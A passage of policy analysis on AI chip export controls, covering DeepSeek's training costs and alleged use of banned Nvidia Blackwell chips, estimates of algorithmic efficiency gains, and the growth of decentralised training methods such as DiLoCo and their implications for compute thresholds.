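The best-known example comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips.

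| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training, on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Further training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training, to follow instructions and reason | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The total covers only the final training run, at an assumed rental price, although it became famous as the price of a leading model. It excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and the trial runs in which it compared designs, methods and data. Egan and Heim give a ratio of two to four for the computing used by a whole project compared with its final run. If that ratio holds for V3, the project would have cost $11 million to $22 million in rent, before salaries.

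Some people doubted even the narrower figure. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checked it with standard formulas that predict the computing a model needs from its size and training data. The formulas gave about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. This makes the figure for the final run credible, but the formulas can't be used to work out how many experiments came before it.

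*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse but took 30.84 million hours on H100s to train, 11 times as many hours as V3. Much of the difference probably comes from V3's design, a *mixture of experts*. V3 has 671 billion weights, but it sends each token to only a few groups of them, called experts, so it uses 37 billion for each token. Llama uses all 405 billion of its weights for every token, about 11 times as many as V3.

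This design creates a lot of traffic, because a token's experts may be on different machines. In V3, communication would have taken about as long as calculation. DeepSeek's engineers wrote a scheduling program, DualPipe, that sends some data between chips while the chips calculate with other data. They also limited each token to experts on at most four machines. They did most calculations with 8-bit numbers, which are faster. In tests on smaller models, this changed the loss by less than 0.25%.

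BIS had concluded in 2023 that chips with slower connections were nearly as good for training as those with faster ones, and V3 supports that judgement. Nvidia may have helped DeepSeek. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reports that John Moolenaar, chairman of the House China committee, claimed Nvidia gave DeepSeek technical support in using H800s for its reasoning model, R1.

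V3 also shows how much a company could do below the 758-chip threshold of the November 2026 rule. DeepSeek's own cluster would have been well above that threshold, but 757 similar chips could supply V3's 2.788 million chip-hours in about five months if DeepSeek's code ran equally well on a smaller cluster.

### Code that others can use

DeepSeek described these methods in detail and has published some of its later code. For its next major model, the company wrote a program that combines calculation and communication even more closely. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) states that each gigabyte per second of connection speed between chips is enough for 6.1 trillion operations per second, and that faster connections bring little further benefit. The program therefore works with slower connections, which makes limits on connection speed less effective.

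DeepSeek tested this approach on both Nvidia and Huawei chips and released the Nvidia version as MegaMoE. Models ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast with it, and nearly twice as fast in some cases, such as generating answers for reinforcement learning. The gain in the main training stage could differ.

On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek also released Huawei versions of several public programs, including DeepGEMM, which multiplies tables of numbers, and DeepEP, which moves data between experts. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe this as an exchange in which Huawei gets a leading developer to make its chips useful and DeepSeek gets chips it can buy. Since the code is public, other Chinese developers can use it too.

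### The chips behind the 2026 models

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights, uses 49 billion of them for each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. At six operations for each weight used per token, its main training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as V3's and almost exactly what 758 H100s could perform in a year.

Much less is certain about the chips DeepSeek used. Huawei said that DeepSeek used its chips for some of V4's training, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*. DeepSeek has acknowledged using Nvidia chips but has not said whether they were subject to export bans.

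Others allege that DeepSeek used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars companies from shipping to China. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a report in which unnamed sources said smugglers had installed the chips in data centres in permitted countries, waited for inspectors to approve them, then dismantled and shipped them to China. Nvidia replied that such smuggling "seems far-fetched" but that it follows up every tip, according to ICT Business' *China Rejects Claims It Was Spying on Nvidia*.

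In February 2026 a senior American official, also unnamed, said DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, probably in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew, and DeepSeek did not respond, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026).

Technical evidence followed in November, in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Training starts from random weights, which a chip generates on many processor cores at once. Their pattern depends on a starting number, the *seed*, and on how many cores share the work. Nvidia's H100 generation uses 132 cores, while Blackwell chips use 148 or 152, as Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* explains. Traces of the initial weights survive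 in the finished ones, so an investigator can try combinations of seed and core count until one reproduces those traces.

V4-Pro matched a chip with 152 cores, and the smaller V4-Flash matched one with 148. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. This is strong evidence that DeepSeek created V4's starting weights on Blackwells. DeepSeek probably trained V4 on them too, but the fingerprint can't prove that.

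The fingerprint also doesn't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. DeepSeek could have rented them abroad. Tom's Hardware believed this was still legal in mid-November, but BIS now maintains that some rentals already needed a licence. Unemployment Labs estimates that V4-Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for two to three months, with a plausible range of 750 to 6,000. The researchers are not confident in these counts, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*.

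If DeepSeek did train V4 on Blackwells, the model is weaker evidence that good code can replace good chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

Huawei's chips have not yet publicly passed the same test. In June 2026, the Shenzhen government said that a cluster of about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips had post-trained V4-Pro (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training starts from a finished base model and usually takes far less computing than training the base model. For V3, it took only 0.2% of the chip-hours. Chinese chipmakers still struggle with training (Feng, 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*). V5 may provide better evidence, since DeepSeek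 reportedly plans to train it mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*).

### How fast efficiency improves

Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much computing it took to reach the same level of performance in different years. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition and found that the best new method needed 44 times less computing than AlexNet, a model from 2012, to match its accuracy.

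Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that estimates of progress from better methods depend on the level of performance chosen as the target. An old method can reach an easy target with a little extra computing, so the progress looks small, but it might need almost unlimited computing to reach a hard target, so better methods appear to explain nearly everything.

For language models, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from a formula that predicts a model's loss:

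L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited weights and data, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow over time, as if better methods had made the model larger and given it more data:

N_eff = N × eᵃᵗ  and  D_eff = D × eᵇᵗ

*t* is the number of years since the starting year, and *a* and *b* are the rates of improvement. Physical compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows by a factor of eᵃ⁺ᵇ each year. In data from 2012 to 2023, this factor was about 3.

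Later estimates are higher and vary much more. In December 2025 Epoch AI put the annual improvement at about sixfold, with a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50. The same month, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated 16-fold to 60-fold. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

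The table applies each estimate to a one-year training run that needs 758 chips today.

| Estimate | Annual improvement | Chips needed for the same result next year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 3 | 253 |
| Epoch AI, central figure | 6 | 126 |
| Epoch AI, range | 1 to 50 | 758 to 15 |
| MIRI, catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 47 to 13 |

MIRI measured something different from Ho and colleagues. It followed the models that reached each level with the least training, and counted post-training as well as the main stage. Its figure describes how quickly others can catch up with a known result, which is easier than being first. The figure is probably too high as a measure of training methods alone, because newer models may have been trained on some of the test questions, and reasoning models score better partly by using more computing when they answer.

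The other estimates are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that changing some statistical assumptions could change the estimates nearly tenfold, and that much of the progress may come from better training data. The highest rates cannot continue for long. At a 60-fold improvement per year, a run that needs 758 chips now would need less than one chip in two years, but a large model's weights do not fit on one chip.

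Even the historical rate of improvement quickly weakens a fixed threshold. To keep covering models of the same quality, BIS would have to lower its limit from 12 million TPP to 4 million after a year of threefold improvement, or to 2 million after a year of sixfold improvement. The 2 million limit would cover a customer with about 126 H100s, which rent for roughly $2.2 million a year. Many companies that don't plan to build a leading model spend that much.

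Better code also improves chips that are already in use, and a government can't stop their owners from downloading it once it is public.

### Why a gap may remain

Pilz, Heim and Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that greater efficiency does not necessarily close the gap between leading developers and everyone else, because leading developers can use the same methods. They distinguish an *access effect*, which lets more developers reach a given level of performance, from a *performance effect*, which lets each developer achieve more with the same budget.

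Suppose a leader can afford 10²⁶ operations and a follower 10²⁴. If the methods of both become three times as efficient, their effective compute rises to 3 × 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁴, and the leader still has 100 times as much. With an unchanged budget, the follower would match the leader's original model after

log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2 years

At a sixfold improvement it would take about 2.6 years, and by then the leader would have advanced further. Leaders have also increased their spending faster than others and may keep their best methods private, which widens the gap. The gap narrows when a task has a performance ceiling, because a system that is already 99% accurate can hardly improve. A leader that publishes its weights removes the barrier for everyone.

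This is a good reply if chip restrictions are meant to keep one country ahead of another, but less helpful if they are meant to stop dangerous groups from gaining a particular ability. A group that can train a model to help design a pathogen has that ability however far ahead the leader is. Pilz, Heim and Brown suggest that leaders could use their head start to build defences, as Project Glasswing does in cybersecurity. They think this may not work in biotechnology, where attackers could have a large advantage.

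The lead can also be short. DeepSeek judged that V4-Pro was three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning, which is similar to Epoch AI's general estimate for open models. DeepSeek's own computing and methods may not fully explain how small the gap is, since the official who spoke to Reuters also alleged that the company had distilled American models.

### Training at sites that seldom communicate

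The controls on cloud services and data centres work best when a training run happens in one place. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that in ordinary training, the chips compare their adjustments to the weights several times a second, so they need very fast connections.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two ways to spread out a training run. A large company can link its own data centres, or many separate owners can pool their chips over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches the first, a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Governments could easily find these sites, because each would be an enormous building with its own power supply. A pool of small owners would be much harder to find.

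Slow connections are the main obstacle for such a pool. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model like V3 needs about 235,000 updates during training. At a typical home upload speed of about 60 million bits per second, exchanging each update would take eight days, and the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

*DiLoCo*, a method that Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, makes the exchanges much rarer:

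1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains its own copy on different data for up to 500 steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site sends the total change in its weights, Δ.
4. The system averages these changes, updates the shared weights and sends them back for the next round.

The shared update is

θ ← θ + η × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ)/k

where *k* is the number of sites and η sets the size of the adjustment. With 500 steps between exchanges, the communication time in the example falls from 5,000 years to ten. If the sites also send 4-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, it falls to about 15 months. A newer version sends part of the update while training continues, so the chips spend less time waiting.

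The copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which makes training less effective. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the computing by about 1.5. If each further eightfold increase in sites had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times as many operations as a single cluster. Nobody has shown that this pattern holds at that scale.

A developer with a few medium-sized clusters would lose much less. If a Chinese company split 3,500 H100s equally between five unconnected providers to stay below BIS's threshold, the same pattern implies that DiLoCo would reduce the chips' effective computing power by a factor of about 1.4, to that of roughly 2,600 H100s. That is still more than DeepSeek used for V3. DiLoCo also greatly reduces the traffic between sites, which Seferis and Fist hoped providers would measure.

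Chips that could communicate quickly only within fixed groups could train together in the same way, with each group acting as one DiLoCo site.

### The largest public runs

Several small companies have trained models over the internet. Most of these runs were *pretraining*, which starts from random weights, but INTELLECT-2 started from an existing open model and improved it through reinforcement learning.

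| Model | Developer | Weights | Type of training | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | Pretraining | Approved in advance |
| Consilience | Nous Research | 40 billion | Pretraining | Approved in advance |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | 72 billion | Pretraining | Open to anyone |
| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | Pretraining | Open to anyone; 330 machines |
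| INTELLECT-2 | Prime Intellect | 32 billion | Reinforcement learning | More than 800 machines |

INTELLECT-1 used DiLoCo, with its machines exchanging results as 8-bit numbers every 100 steps. They worked independently for about 38 minutes and then spent seven minutes on each exchange, so communication took up roughly a sixth of the time. The model trained on a trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10²² operations. It scored similarly on Epoch AI's index of ability to a conventional model from the same period that had used about as much computing.

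*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a much larger pretraining run, which anyone could join. The finished model was competitive with conventionally trained models of similar size, including a 70-billion-weight Llama. The comparison is rough, because the models differed in their training data and methods.

A home computer cannot hold a whole model of that size, so Pluralis Research divided its model into consecutive stages and gave each participant one. *Agora* (2026) explains that the participants pass intermediate results to one another and that no single party ever has all the weights. The machines, most of which had consumer chips, joined and left throughout the 40 days. The model trained on 500 billion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb took about 2.6 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of V3's main training.

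Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across scattered machines because most of them only generate attempts at a task, and they can use a copy of the model that is a few updates old. In INTELLECT-2, these machines did four times as much computing as the ones that changed the weights. But the project started from an open model, so somebody else had already done the expensive pretraining. For INTELLECT-3, a larger project of the same kind, Prime Intellect used a conventional central cluster. These projects show how far scattered owners can improve an open model, but not whether they could train an equally strong one from scratch.

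### The distance to the frontier

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest pretraining runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computation than was used to train leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. The largest active network, on which Covenant AI was training its model, performed about 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second. That is about what 2,300 H100 chips would deliver at 40% of their top speed, but 300 times less than a leading data centre.

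Decentralised training had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both rates continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that decentralised networks will find enough chips to do so by 2030. It considers slow connections a smaller problem, because developers have not yet combined all the methods for coping with them.

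Past projects give some idea of how many chips volunteers might contribute. Folding@home, in which people lent their computers for protein research, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. A training network of that size could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly as many as GPT-4's training took. The Bitcoin network, whose members are paid for their computing, has equipment worth about $30 billion. The same investment in AI chips could support a run of around 3 × 10²⁷ operations, enough for a leading model.

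An open network of this kind has no cloud provider that could check who the customer is or close the account. Many participants would use gaming chips, which the Chip Security Act exempts. A government could still prosecute the organisers or block their website, and the project would be hard to hide because it needs to recruit thousands of strangers. But these measures would do little to stop participants who already had the software and could continue under another name.
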